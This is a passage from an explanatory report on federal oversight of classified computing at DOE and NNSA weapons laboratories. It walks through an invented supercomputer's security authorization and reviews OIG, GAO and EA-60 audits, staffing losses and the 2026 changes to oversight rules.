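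The assessors then test the controls. They should not be the people who installed them, and for a machine like Alder the authorizing official should insist on this separation. They may be staff from another part of the laboratory, employees of an outside company or federal employees. NIST's guide to assessments, which CNSS has adopted, describes three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff and testing the system directly. Order 205.1D also calls for penetration tests where applicable, and for exercises in which one team attacks a system while another defends it, with the results going to the authorizing official.

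To check the control that limits who can open warhead files, for example, an assessor could read the policy, ask the administrators how they add and remove users, and log in as an ordinary user to try to open a restricted file. The login test matters because GAO's testers at Los Alamos found many weaknesses that the laboratory's own tests had missed.

### The plan of action and the official's decision

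Alder's assessors find five faults. Staff fix two within days by changing a default password on the management network and installing the latest security patch on a login node. The other three go into the plan of action and milestones.

| Weakness | Who fixes it | Deadline | Protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 users who changed projects can still open files from their old ones | Managers of the weapons projects | 30 days | These users can't log in |
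| Two administrators can delete the records of their own actions | Computing division | 90 days | A server that they don't control keeps copies |
| Nobody has tried to restore the storage from a backup | Storage team | 180 days | Users copy important results to the archive |

Order 205.1D requires a plan of action for any system with a known issue. The plan would list the cost of each repair. The department's central records must include problems that a site can't fix within 30 days or without significant resources. A site that doesn't intend to fix a vulnerability, at least for now, may instead write a letter accepting the risk. Such a letter needs more scrutiny than a repair plan because it has no deadline, so people may forget the problem.

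The authorizing official now receives the security plan, the assessors' report and the plan of action, and has three choices.

A full authority to operate lets Alder run without special restrictions until the approval expires. The remaining weaknesses stay listed in the plan of action. The official might grant it if the only concerns were the untested backup and the administrators' access to the logs.

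A conditional authority lets Alder run with limits. In the letter, the official might allow only the 150 users who have a need to know everything on the machine, until the managers have corrected the other users' access. Order 205.1D says that an official should allow enough time to meet the conditions. The unrestricted authority that follows covers only the rest of the original term.

The official can also deny the authority. In Carbone's chart, severe problems with the documents alone can lead to a denial. For Alder, the official should refuse if the assessors could become administrators from an ordinary account, or if they never tested the management network. A refusal would leave the laboratory with an idle supercomputer worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, and its director would probably call NNSA headquarters, so the official would need backing from above.

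A good authorization letter identifies the equipment inside the boundary, the highest classification and the Sigma categories allowed, the expiry date, any conditions and the main risks the official has accepted. It should also list the changes the laboratory may not make without asking, since unclear rules about this contributed to the unapproved changes that auditors found in 2008. Order 205.1D leaves each official to judge whether a change is significant.

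### What forces a new decision

An authority to operate lasts until it expires or until a significant security change makes a new one necessary. Replacing a failed compute node with an identical one wouldn't count. Adding 500 nodes of the same model might need only an updated plan and some testing. Alder would probably need a new decision if the laboratory:

- added Sigma 14 data or raised the classification to Top Secret;
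- opened the machine to users at another laboratory;
- replaced the storage system or the software that controls access to it;
- moved the machine to another building.

Moving the machine to a new building would mean different physical protection and a new check for leaking signals. Opening it to another laboratory might not change any equipment, but it would change who could try to reach the data, and Alder's official would have to rely on that laboratory to control its own users.

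Between authorization decisions, staff monitor the machine. Order 205.1D requires them to watch what users do and to know what normal network traffic looks like so that they can recognize anything unusual. NNSA must update its register of cybersecurity risks every quarter, and the site tests its response to incidents every year. If staff suspect that someone has broken into Alder, the laboratory must report it to federal security officials and NNSA's response center, and through NNSA to the National Manager, the official responsible for national security systems across the government.

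Order 205.1D limits an extension of an authorization to operate to one year and allows it for only seven reasons, which don't include staff simply being busy. The reasons include retiring the system, merging it into another approved system, finishing a major upgrade, and a contract dispute that delays the security assessment.

Another permitted reason is a move to ongoing authorization, in which the official reviews a steady flow of monitoring results instead of reassessing the whole system every few years. This suits a machine that changes constantly, provided someone reads the results. If the monitoring is weak, the approval could become permanent in practice, and the laboratory would lose the only review that required outsiders to examine everything.

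### Moving data in and out

Alder has no connection to the internet, but its users still need software, security patches and data from outside, and some results have to be transferred out.

Moving unclassified files onto a classified system threatens secrecy less than moving files off it, though an incoming file could carry malicious code. If a physicist wants an open-source mathematics library, for example, a staff member downloads it on an unclassified computer, checks that it matches the publisher's copy and scans it. The file then crosses on a disk that never returns to the unclassified side, or through a cross-domain solution, which is equipment that moves data between networks of different classification under set rules. Order 205.1D requires sites to keep an inventory of their cross-domain solutions; an unlisted one would be an unmonitored route out of the classified network.

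The laboratory needs stricter checks for data leaving Alder. If the physicist wants to show a graph at an unclassified conference, someone trained in classification must first decide that its content is unclassified. The graph may be harmless while its file still contains the warhead data used to produce it. Converting the file to a plain image removes most of that risk, and a second person can check the result before the transfer. Wen Ho Lee sent classified files, marked as unclassified, to the open network without anyone's help. In the Pentagon's process for companies, DSS had separate training for data transfer agents, the people allowed to make such transfers. Limiting the job to a few agents also leaves investigators with few people to consider if something goes wrong.

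Order 205.1B allowed staff to send weapons data electronically only over approved classified networks, and only after confirming that the recipient had a need to know. Secret weapons data outside the Sigma categories could go to the Defense Department over its Secret-level network without a second layer of encryption, or to other weapons sites over DOE's Enterprise Secure Network. Order 205.1D leaves the protection of Restricted Data to separate orders on information security, classification and weapons data.

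Removable media remain the simplest way to take a lot of data out of a building. DeVault sent the department's 2007 manual to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to put new requirements on removable media into effect. The department cancelled the manual three years later, but Order 205.1D still encourages settings that reduce the risk from removable drives and requires rules for encrypting portable devices. The best protection for Alder is to disable every port that staff don't need and lock the racks.

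Finally, the laboratory has to dispose of the machine's own disks. Drives fail regularly in a storage system with thousands of them, and a vendor normally expects to get a faulty drive back under warranty. A drive from Alder holds Secret Restricted Data even if it no longer works, so the laboratory has to keep it, pay for replacement terms that allow this, and then erase or destroy it by a method the authorizing official has approved.

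## Audits under the newer rules, 2011 to 2026

Since the department adopted its newer rules in 2011, auditors have checked several times whether authorizing officials receive the risk information they need, but they have published less about classified computers than they did in 2008 and 2009. The DOE Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined the Risk Management Framework only on unclassified systems. GAO reviewed all of NNSA's sites in 2022 but scored their documents without testing their computers. The Office of Enterprise Assessments evaluates classified systems but does not publish those reports.

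### Risks that never reached the authorizing official

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity Risk Management Framework* (2015) covers 25 unclassified systems at six locations: department headquarters, Lawrence Livermore, three civilian laboratories (Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory) and the Y-12 National Security Complex, an NNSA production plant in Tennessee. Auditors chose the locations by judgment, so the results don't describe the whole department.

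None of the six had told its authorizing officials about all the known risks. At headquarters, the operators of one system left out risks they considered unimportant. In another case, staff reporting the yearly test results omitted a weakness that an official had once accepted, so it could have appeared fixed. At the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, one system ran for four years before federal officials first decided whether its risks were acceptable.

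At Livermore, the contractor lowered a system's risk rating without asking the authorizing official. Contractor and federal staff there argued that a lower rating meant less risk. The auditors answered that NIST counts a change as significant whether it makes a system more or less secure. The auditors were right, because the rating determines which controls a system needs, so a contractor that can lower it alone can also drop controls.

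Y-12's approved approach went further, letting the contractor run an unclassified system without formally consulting the official as long as the contractor could reduce the remaining risk to a low level. After the auditors finished their work there, the official withdrew it because the contractor had operated systems outside the arrangement's limits.

The most worrying example came from an NNSA site that the auditors did not name. After a successful attack on one system, staff changed one of its controls, which made the system easier for users to reach but weakened its protection. Nobody updated the security plan or told the authorizing official, who was then responsible for a system less secure than the plan described.

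Weak testing also left officials poorly informed. Brookhaven had not thoroughly tested the controls on any of its three systems in the sample, and some of its staff were testing controls they had installed themselves. At another site, testers accepted the responsible official's assurance that managers reviewed the access of employees who changed jobs, without looking at any records. Y-12 had no documents showing how it had put in place about 40 percent of the required controls for two of its systems.

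Several sites also counted reviews by the OIG, GAO and the Office of Enterprise Assessments toward their own yearly tests. The auditors objected that such reviews might not examine any one system in enough detail. Outside reviewers look at only a sample, partly to judge the site's own testing, so a site that relies on them for its testing leaves most of its controls unchecked.

The department was then moving toward continuous authorization, also called ongoing authorization, which depends on steady monitoring. None of the six locations had fully developed a plan for that monitoring. Federal officials still approved Brookhaven's move to continuous authorization, though the laboratory had reported weaknesses in testing its controls, replacing cybersecurity staff who had left and training those who remained.

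The auditors blamed both the rules and the supervision. Order 205.1B tied sites to a particular edition of NIST's controls, so they were slow to consider newer editions. The order also made agreement on acceptable risk the starting point of its approach, but four years later only NNSA had written an overall risk statement for its sites to build on.

NNSA only partly accepted the recommendation to improve policies, arguing that the policies were adequate and the problem was how people applied them. The evidence supports both sides. As the auditors replied, the department's order did prescribe outdated controls. But Y-12 had also failed to adopt requirements that NNSA had issued more than two years earlier and had expected its sites to adopt in 12 to 18 months.

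Some of these faults could not have occurred in the same form on classified systems. An arrangement like the one at Y-12 would have broken the stricter rules on who approves classified systems. Other faults resemble ones already found on those systems. In 2008, the OIG found that site officials had left a weak password practice out of the plans for classified systems because they did not think it was a risk, much as the headquarters staff did with their own list.

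### GAO's scores for NNSA and its contractors

GAO studied NNSA and its seven site contractors from March 2020 to September 2022. It divided NNSA's technology into three groups: traditional information technology, which includes supercomputers and the other systems used to design weapons; operational technology, which controls factories and buildings; and the electronics inside the weapons.

GAO then took six basic practices from the guidance of the White House budget office, NIST and the Committee on National Security Systems, and rated each organization on a five-point scale. An organization had fully implemented a practice if it addressed every element in the guidance. It had substantially implemented the practice if it covered more than half of the elements, partially if about half, and minimally if only a minority. The lowest rating, "not implemented", meant that it had covered none.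 These were the ratings for traditional computing in May 2022:

| Practice | NNSA | Livermore | Los Alamos | Sandia | Contractors with the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assign roles for managing risk | Full | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | 2 of 7 |
| 2. Maintain a strategy for managing risk | Full | Full | Substantial | Substantial | 4 of 7 |
| 3. Maintain policies and plans | Partial | Full | Full | Full | 7 of 7 |
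| 4. Assess risks across the organization | Full | Full | Full | Full | 7 of 7 |
| 5. Name the controls that systems can inherit | Full | Full | Full | Full | 7 of 7 |
| 6. Maintain a strategy for continuous monitoring | Partial | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | 0 of 7 |

NNSA fully met four of the six practices, and all the contractors fully met three. The weapons laboratories did better than some of the production sites.

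GAO based these scores on policies, strategies and risk assessments, interviews with officials and contractors, and some of the assessments by the Office of Enterprise Assessments. Its staff did not scan a network or try to open files that should have been closed to them, as GAO's testers had done at Los Alamos in 2008 and 2009. They also left out every practice that applies to individual systems, so they did not examine whether any particular authority to operate was justified. A laboratory could therefore earn the top rating on the fourth practice by writing a thorough assessment of an insecure network.

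A missing passage in a document can also make a laboratory look worse than it is. NIST lists seven elements that a continuous monitoring strategy should include. Sandia's strategy left out supply chain risk, which its purchasing policies covered, and Livermore's left out two elements that the laboratory had addressed in other documents. GAO marked both down because the guidance calls for a single strategy. That standard is reasonable, since someone reading only the strategy would not know about the other documents, but the omissions don't mean that either laboratory was ignoring the risk.

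The gap at Los Alamos was more serious. Its plan covered continuous monitoring and ongoing authorization but did not explain how staff should check the controls that software can't. Software can report a missing patch, but someone has to check in person whether a rack is locked or whether a scanner in a vault appears in the security plan. The losses of 2006 involved controls of this kind.

NNSA's strategy was weaker than its laboratories' strategies. It mostly covered monitoring individual systems and left out four of the seven elements, including how to monitor the organization as a whole and who should receive security reports. NNSA had not been using the latest NIST guidance, from December 2018. Its officials blamed competing priorities and a shortage of staff. In March 2022, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, had found evidence that the office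 in charge of NNSA's computing might be severely understaffed.

On the first practice, all three weapons laboratories lost marks because their plans did not describe the duties of the authorizing official's designated representative, who handles much of the official's daily risk management. The contractor at the Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear weapon parts, left out four such roles, including its own chief information officer's.

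The contractor at the Nevada site first told GAO that it did not plan to write a monitoring strategy and would rely on its existing documents. After reading a draft of GAO's findings, it decided to write one.

NNSA did worse on the other two groups. It had not fully implemented any of the six practices for operational technology, and its officials estimated that the sites had more than 200,000 unique pieces of it. They were managing this equipment under rules written for ordinary computers. Modern supercomputers depend on power and cooling equipment of this kind, which an attacker could use to shut a machine down without reaching its data. NNSA had fully implemented one practice for the electronics in weapons.

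### Contractors who did not think subcontractors were their job

The operating contracts require the laboratories to make sure their subcontractors follow NNSA's cybersecurity rules. Three of the seven contractors, at Los Alamos, Kansas City and the Nevada site, told GAO they had no contractual duty to monitor subcontractors' compliance.

The contractors' monitoring of subcontractors' security varied by site. Los Alamos asked subcontractors for security plans and followed up with interviews. It said it couldn't afford to check every vendor, so it gave priority to those with access to classified networks or sensitive information. The Nevada contractor argued that it didn't need to check, because subcontractors had to do their sensitive work on the site's own systems. GAO could not confirm that NNSA had accepted this reasoning. Kansas City spent its limited budget on NNSA's systems instead.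 Sandia and the contractor for Y-12 and the Pantex plant in Texas monitored subcontractors frequently or were setting up a process to do so. Livermore generally checked once a year.

Los Alamos had the most reason to take a broader view of its duties, because the woman who took classified documents home in 2006 worked for a subcontractor, and the security plan for her room omitted the subcontractor's scanners. A more recent warning came in May 2021, when ransomware attackers hit Sol Oriens, a small research company that worked for an NNSA contractor, and posted invoices for NNSA contracts online, according to press accounts that GAO cited. The company said it had no indication that the attack involved classified information.

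NNSA officials confirmed in March 2021 that the agency did not grade its contractors on this work. At a later meeting, a senior official told GAO that NNSA would start immediately. In January 2022, officials could not say whether it had done so, and they argued that the general criteria were enough.

### What became of the nine recommendations

GAO made nine recommendations, and NNSA agreed with all of them. Several depended on the revised directive that NNSA eventually issued in September 2024.

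| No. | What GAO asked NNSA to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish revising its cybersecurity directive and review it every three years | Closed after the directive came out |
| 2 | Complete the continuous monitoring strategies | Open in GAO's 2024 update |
| 3 | Assign all the risk management roles | Open in GAO's 2024 update |
| 4 | Have every site maintain a full risk management strategy | Open in GAO's 2024 update |
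| 5 | Work out what operational technology security needs | Closed; NNSA wrote a business case in February 2024 |
| 6 | Write a risk strategy for weapon electronics | Closed; NNSA wrote one in September 2023 |
| 7 | Tell contractors that they must monitor subcontractors | Partly addressed in GAO's 2024 update |
| 8 | Grade contractors on that monitoring | Closed; NNSA changed its guidance in December 2022 |
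| 9 | Require outside validation of contractors' and subcontractors' security | Open in GAO's 2024 update |

The seventh recommendation, on telling contractors about subcontractors, has probably been closed since. It was on GAO's priority list, pending a revised cybersecurity policy. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), the department carried out three priority recommendations after June 2024, one of them by issuing such a policy.

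NNSA held that the new directive would also settle the second, third, fourth and ninth recommendations. This makes sense for the ninth, because GAO had asked only for a sentence in the directive. For the others, GAO had asked for finished strategies and named people at each site. A directive can order a contractor to write a strategy, but GAO would need to read the strategy to know whether it was complete.

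GAO closed the eighth recommendation on similarly thin evidence. NNSA had revised its guidance for evaluating contractors to mention their duty to check subcontractors. The change makes a lower grade possible for neglecting that duty, but does not show that any contractor has received one.

The Department of Energy and GAO also sometimes disagree about whether a recommendation has been carried out. The department's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* listed two recommendations from a 2016 GAO report on whistleblowers as closed, one since 2017 and the other since 2020. GAO still considered both open in October 2025. In July 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* put the department's implementation rate at 73 percent, compared with 77 percent across the government for recommendations made five years earlier.

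### Unclassified systems, year by year

The OIG's yearly evaluations under FISMA are the only regular public measure of the department's cybersecurity. They cover unclassified systems at 28 or 29 locations, NNSA's among them, and the auditors scan computers and test controls as well as reading documents. Their recommendations can be followed from one year to the next:

| Fiscal year | Open from earlier years | Of those, closed | New | Open at the end of the year |
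|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 73 | 45 | 39 | 67 |
| 2024 | 63 | 19 | 79 | 120 |
| 2025 | Not public | Not public | 73 issued, some in repeated findings | Not public |

The OIG counted 67 open recommendations at the end of one year but 63 at the start of the next, so the figures don't match exactly. In fiscal year 2024, the department also closed three of the new recommendations before the year ended.

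The share of old recommendations that the department closed fell from 62 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024, while the number of new ones doubled. The auditors tested only one more location than the year before, so a wider search does not explain the increase. Part of the fall in closures occurred because three sites asked the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General not to retest their old findings. They had not finished the repairs, so those findings stayed open automatically.

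Recommendations on continuous monitoring, a practice that no NNSA contractor had fully met in GAO's review, rose from 3 in fiscal year 2023 to 18 in 2024, the largest proportional increase. One system had last received an authority to operate in 2014, under rules that required a new one every three years. Staff began the reauthorization in fiscal year 2017 but never completed it, partly because the site had decided to retire the system. When the auditors arrived, the system was still running and many of its weaknesses had not been addressed. The department's current order would limit such a delay to one year.

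Another site had reviewed only 18 percent of the controls on a system whose failure could do severe harm. At a third site, the staff who controlled access also controlled the audit records, a problem auditors had also found on classified systems in 2008. The auditors also scored six locations from 1 to 5 on how well they managed privileged accounts, including separation of duties. None scored above 3, and level 4 counts as effective. Five of the six reached level 4 on phishing-resistant logins for privileged users.

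Some inventories were also incomplete. In fiscal year 2023, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that one site's equipment list was missing 310 servers. An earlier review that the office drew on had found 227 cloud-based systems in use at five locations where the department knew of 103.

Sites were also slow to adopt new requirements. In fiscal year 2024, 82 of the 101 systems at four sites still followed an edition of NIST's controls that NIST had withdrawn in September 2021. Officials there said they lacked resources and considered other weaknesses more urgent.

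Martin (2018), in *Inspector General Reviews DOE's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program*, reported that year's evaluation had found lapses in fixing vulnerabilities, configuring systems and controlling access. Auditors were still reporting all three problems in 2024.

The public knows less about fiscal year 2025. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) reported 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years, and 73 recommendations. Managers at two locations rejected nine recommendations, but the auditors kept these open because their test results supported them. The OIG withheld the status of every finding as too sensitive to publish. Some of the 73 recommendations belong to repeated findings, so comparing them with the previous year's 79 new recommendations doesn't show whether the backlog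 has shrunk. The OIG did not publish the equivalent letter for fiscal year 2024, *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), but it released a full evaluation six months later.

### The 2026 audit of how the department governs its computing

The DOE Office of Inspector General also hired the accounting firm KPMG to assess whether the department as a whole, rather than individual sites, had a working structure for governing cybersecurity and information technology. The office published *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* in May 2026, but only as a short summary. KPMG identified eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, and the department accepted all of them.

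Three of KPMG's findings bear on how the department approves systems. Some contracts, policies and requirements were outdated. An outdated contract can leave a laboratory following cybersecurity rules the department has already replaced. The department also lacked a complete inventory of its information systems and had not fully implemented a program to monitor risk.

KPMG also wanted the department to verify the information that headquarters collects from its sites. Headquarters needs reliable information to set sensible priorities, and the department has misreported before, greatly overstating its share of accredited systems for fiscal year 2003.

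The summary gives no results for individual sites and doesn't separate classified systems from unclassified ones. It fits with the OIG's yearly list of management challenges from five months earlier. In that list, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk, the OIG warned that the department had no organization-wide framework for governing artificial intelligence and cybersecurity.

### What the numbers can show about classified systems

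Outsiders have to infer from this material how well Los Alamos or Livermore protects its classified computers, and most of the counts do not help. The OIG does not name the sites, so none of the 120 open recommendations can be tied to a weapons laboratory. The number of recommendations is also a poor measure, because one may involve updating a single document while another covers hundreds of unpatched servers. NNSA raised a related problem in 2011, when it objected to how the OIG had characterized its findings. The agency had an interest in a milder description, but its objection has some merit, because a total does not show how serious each problem is.

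The causes of the findings are more useful than the totals. Some weaknesses, such as a web application that accepts malicious input, exist because a system faces the internet, and isolation removes much of that danger. Others come from how an organization works. A site may not know what equipment it owns, two offices may each think the other is responsible for patches, or managers may not tell the authorizing official about a risk. The same contractor runs a laboratory's classified and unclassified networks, so problems like these probably affect both.

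The best evidence for this comes from Los Alamos, where GAO tested the classified and unclassified networks within about a year of each other. It found weak passwords, unfixed software flaws and incomplete risk assessments on both. However, these tests cover only one laboratory and are now more than 15 years old. Classified systems have stricter requirements and get more federal attention, and a laboratory may well have improved them since. Unlike the OIG's counts, GAO's 2022 ratings cover the organizations that run classified supercomputers, but they are based on plans rather than tests of the machines.

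### The SharePoint intrusion of July 2025

In July 2025 attacks on Microsoft SharePoint, software that organizations use to store and share documents, showed how the two kinds of network differ in practice. Hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in copies that organizations ran on their own servers. The version in Microsoft's cloud was not affected. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to Chinese hacking groups.

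The Energy Department confirmed that the attacks began affecting it on July 18 and reached NNSA. It said that they hit a very small number of systems, which it was restoring, and that its wide use of Microsoft's cloud had limited the damage. Bloomberg, citing a person with knowledge of the matter, reported that the intruders were not known to have obtained any sensitive or classified information.

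That last statement is weaker than a finding that the attackers obtained nothing, and it came within days of the attack, before investigators could have finished their work. It is still believable for classified data, because the attackers needed to reach a vulnerable server over a network and the classified networks have no connection to the internet.

Isolation would not have fixed the flaw. If a laboratory ran the same software on a classified network, its server would have been just as vulnerable to anyone already inside until staff carried the patch across and installed it. Microsoft had publicly warned of the flaw, so an insider with a clearance could have known about it and would have had some time to try to exploit it.

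## Fewer federal overseers and new powers for the National Security Agency, 2025 to 2026

EA-60, the office that evaluates the Energy Department's classified systems each year, also tests whether a laboratory would notice an insider exploiting an unpatched server. Since the start of 2025, NNSA has lost nearly 12 percent of its federal staff, the president has dismissed the department's inspector general, and the department has rewritten the order that governs EA-60's work. In June 2026 the White House put its budget office, with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), in charge of overseeing classified systems at civilian agencies, a category that includes NNSA.

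### How EA-60 tests a laboratory

EA-60 plans about 15 to 18 assessments a year across the Department of Energy, some of them unannounced. According to the office's 2025 program plan, assessors read a site's policies, interview its staff and check how well it fixes known problems. They also test the network using an insider's tactics to see whether the site detects them and how it responds. When they find a weakness, they may exploit it to show how much harm a spy or a malicious employee could do.

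On Alder, the invented cluster, a tester might log in as an ordinary user and try to open files from a project the user doesn't work on. If the files opened, the tester could try to gain an administrator's powers and time how long the laboratory took to react. The team would then look for the cause. If the user had kept old access after changing jobs, correcting the permissions on those files would solve little, because the laboratory's process for removing access had failed. Such a test is much closer to GAO's tests at Los Alamos in 2008 and 2009 than to its 2022 scoring of documents.

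A few people at the site have to know about an unannounced test. Under the Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), the order that now governs the office, these "trusted agents" help plan the test and can make decisions about it for their organization. Without them, a laboratory that detected the testers might mistake the test for a real attack and shut down a weapons network. EA-60 must use as few trusted agents as possible, because each one makes a leak more likely.

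Testers who find a major vulnerability, one that could lead to serious damage to national security, must tell the responsible manager as soon as possible and follow up in writing within 24 hours. Department managers also check EA-60's results for factual errors. If EA-60 and the managers can't agree, the dispute can go to the deputy secretary of energy, who is responsible for both. GAO also shows its drafts to the agencies it audits, but it makes the final decision on what it publishes.

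### Thirteen years of titles

EA-60 writes about 20 reports a year. It must post the title and date of each one, but it posts the text only if it contains no classified or otherwise controlled information. The public record is therefore mostly a list of titles, the Department of Energy's *Office of Cyber Assessments*, which runs from January 2011 to September 2024. It has these entries for the three weapons laboratories:

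| Laboratory | Title mentions classified systems | Title covers the cybersecurity program in general | Title mentions only unclassified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | August 2011, July 2014, January 2017, June 2020, June 2024 | None | None |
| Los Alamos | July 2022 | August 2012, October 2015, August 2018 | June 2019, December 2023 |
| Sandia | April 2011 | July 2015, February 2020 | None |

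The listed dates show that assessors examined Livermore's classified program five times in 13 years, at intervals of two and a half to four years. At Sandia the intervals were longer than four years, and the list includes no assessment there after February 2020. In 2006, by contrast, the department's inspectors were supposed to examine the classified systems at Los Alamos about every two years. A system at Sandia with a three-year approval could have come up for renewal before any assessor returned.

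The laboratories may have had some testing in between, because EA-60 and its predecessors also assessed networks that link the sites, including NNSA's Enterprise Secure Network in 2014. Only three titles contain "unannounced", and they concern two federal power agencies and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Assessments with less specific titles may have included surprise visits to the weapons laboratories.

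The case for keeping the reports themselves closed is strong. A full report on Livermore's classified network would help foreign spies, and an insider could exploit it before the laboratory had finished the repairs. Staff may also speak more openly to assessors if their mistakes won't become public. Some outsiders do see the reports, and GAO used several in its 2022 study.

But the secrecy also hides information that would be of little use to a spy, such as how many weaknesses assessors found in classified systems, how many they had reported before, and how long the oldest had gone unfixed. The OIG publishes similar counts for unclassified systems without naming the sites, and GAO released a public version of its audit of the Los Alamos classified network. Nobody outside the government can tell whether managers correct reported weaknesses better now than they did in 2008. Yearly totals across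 all classified systems would be a crude measure, but the number of repeated findings would show whether managers act on EA-60's work, and publishing it would not reveal any specific flaw.

### NNSA loses 236 federal employees

EA-60 may visit a laboratory once every three or four years, so NNSA's own staff do most of the oversight in between. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, released in October 2026, reports that NNSA went from 1,991 federal employees early in fiscal year 2025 to 1,755 by the second quarter of fiscal year 2026. These employees oversee about 70,000 contractor employees. If the contractor workforce stayed the same size, the number of contractor employees per federal employee rose from about 35 to 40.

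From the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, NNSA hired 35 people and lost 256, according to *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about GAO's full report. The federal hiring freeze of January 2025 exempted national security positions, but NNSA made little use of the exemption. Of the 256 who left, 112 had accepted a government-wide offer to resign or retire after a period of paid leave. NNSA made no formal layoffs.

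Officials told GAO that they had scaled back some oversight as a result, including of how sites protect nuclear materials. Newhouse (2026) reported the same finding in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. One field office, which GAO did not name, lost about 40 percent of the security staff who do this work. The Los Alamos field office lost about 18 percent of its total staff, and the Nevada office lost about 21 percent.

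Neither GAO's summary nor the account in Bureaucracy Times gives a figure for cybersecurity staff. The 40 percent loss is a poor guide to cybersecurity staffing because it concerns people who oversee the protection of nuclear materials. The 18 percent cut at the Los Alamos office is more worrying because that office oversees the contractor's classified computing. In 2009 it had the equivalent of two full-time people for cybersecurity, and NNSA later concluded that it needed more. In a group that small, one departure can remove much of the office's ability to review security plans, though the cut could also have left the group intact.

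NNSA was short of people before 2025. GAO reported in 2024 that NNSA's own studies had put its need for federal staff at 1,928 full-time equivalents in 2018 and 2,369 in 2020. NNSA began rebuilding its workforce in 2024, then halted its workforce planning in response to presidential directives in early 2025.

NNSA officials told GAO that they would make up for the losses with technology and artificial intelligence, but acknowledged that a lack of staff expertise and restrictions on using AI in classified settings limit what it can do. The restrictions matter most for classified computing. Software could compare a security plan with a scan of the network and list every server missing from the plan, but for a weapons system it would have to run on a classified network and get its own approval. A senior federal employee who understood the risks would still have to sign the authority to operate.

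Funding for federal staff is growing more slowly than funding for the work they oversee. For fiscal year 2027, NNSA requested 10 percent more for federal salaries and expenses and 35 percent more for weapons activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The 35 percent figure leaves out $3.9 billion that a separate law provided for weapons activities. With that money included in the 2026 total, the increase is about 13 percent.

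### The dismissal of the inspector general

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Energy Department's inspector general, Teri Donaldson, along with the inspectors general of more than a dozen other agencies. Federal law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Eight of the dismissed officials, not including Donaldson, sued. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken this law but declined to reinstate the eight.

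The inspector general's office kept working after that. ExecutiveGov noted that in August 2025 the office reported unfixed vulnerabilities in the department's unclassified systems, and in May 2026 it published KPMG's audit of how the department governs its computing. The effect on the office's independence is harder to judge. The office chooses whether to do audits of classified computing like the one in 2008, so an inspector general who feared dismissal could avoid the subject without outsiders being able to tell.

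### New limits on the department's own assessors

On August 13, 2026, the Department of Energy announced that it had rewritten operating rules for its laboratories, plants and sites. The department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents the changes as a way to give scientists more time for research by removing outdated and duplicative requirements. In the first phase, the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in one laboratory's contract, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The order on independent oversight was among the directives revised that month.

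The original version of that order, the Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2015), described the Office of Enterprise Assessments, EA-60's parent office, as independent because it had no part in managing the sites or making policy. In January 2026 the department removed that description and placed the office under its Office of Management. The August version restored the description and has the office report directly to the secretary's office, but it limits what the assessors may examine and how far they may follow up.

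| Subject | Order as amended in January 2026 | Order of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews by others | Assessors coordinate their schedules with managers | Assessors may not repeat a topic that others reviewed in the past 12 months or plan to review in the next 12 |
| Plans to correct weaknesses | The assessors' director could choose to review any plan | Assessors may review a plan if the responsible manager asks |
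| Completed repairs | Assessors had to check selected repairs and confirm that findings were closed | No such requirement |
| Response to a major vulnerability | Managers told their program's head and the assessors within 10 working days | Managers tell their program's head within 5 working days |

The faster response to major vulnerabilities is an improvement, but the end of the requirement to check repairs is a serious loss. The director of Enterprise Assessments must still notify a program's head when managers have failed to fix a finding effectively or on time, but the assessors are now less likely to learn of such failures. Managers must give them information on corrective actions only for major vulnerabilities and imminent dangers, and only on request. For most other weaknesses, the assessors may have to wait until their next visit, which at Sandia has meant more than four years.

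The broadest new limit bars the department's assessors from duplicating "any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems". Read literally, this could exclude much of EA-60's work, because a laboratory's contractor is supposed to check its own cybersecurity too. But the order also requires the office to evaluate the assurance systems, give priority to classified information and certain Sigma categories, and carry out the yearly evaluation of national security systems. Where reviews overlap, assessors may still pursue material concerns about whether the earlier review was adequate.

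The department's complaint about duplication is fair. A weapons laboratory can face reviews by its field office, an NNSA inspection team, EA-60, the OIG and GAO, and each one takes up the time of the people who run the networks. But the earlier reviews often missed problems, as when Los Alamos's own tests missed the open ports in the scanning room. By 2015 several sites were already counting outside reviews toward their own yearly tests, and outside reviewers must now rely on the sites' tests wherever they can. If each side relies on the other, some controls may go untested.

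Thirteen days after the department's announcement, GAO published *DOE Contracting*, a report on companies that clean up nuclear contamination, which also use assurance systems to oversee themselves. GAO concluded that the department had never defined what makes such a system effective, according to Camden (2026), in *GAO Urges DOE to Address Nuclear Cleanup Contractor Oversight Recommendations*. Contractors at the Hanford site in Washington State and at a site in Idaho had received "effective" ratings despite poor performance and safety problems. The weapons laboratories have different contractors, and their systems may be better, but the department was relying more on these systems without an agreed way to judge them.

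The limits on the assessors could take effect without changing the laboratories' contracts, because the assessors work for a federal office. The part of the new order that binds contractors mostly requires them to provide access and correct the problems assessors find. Fermilab's contract included the order by August 18.

### A presidential memorandum for classified systems

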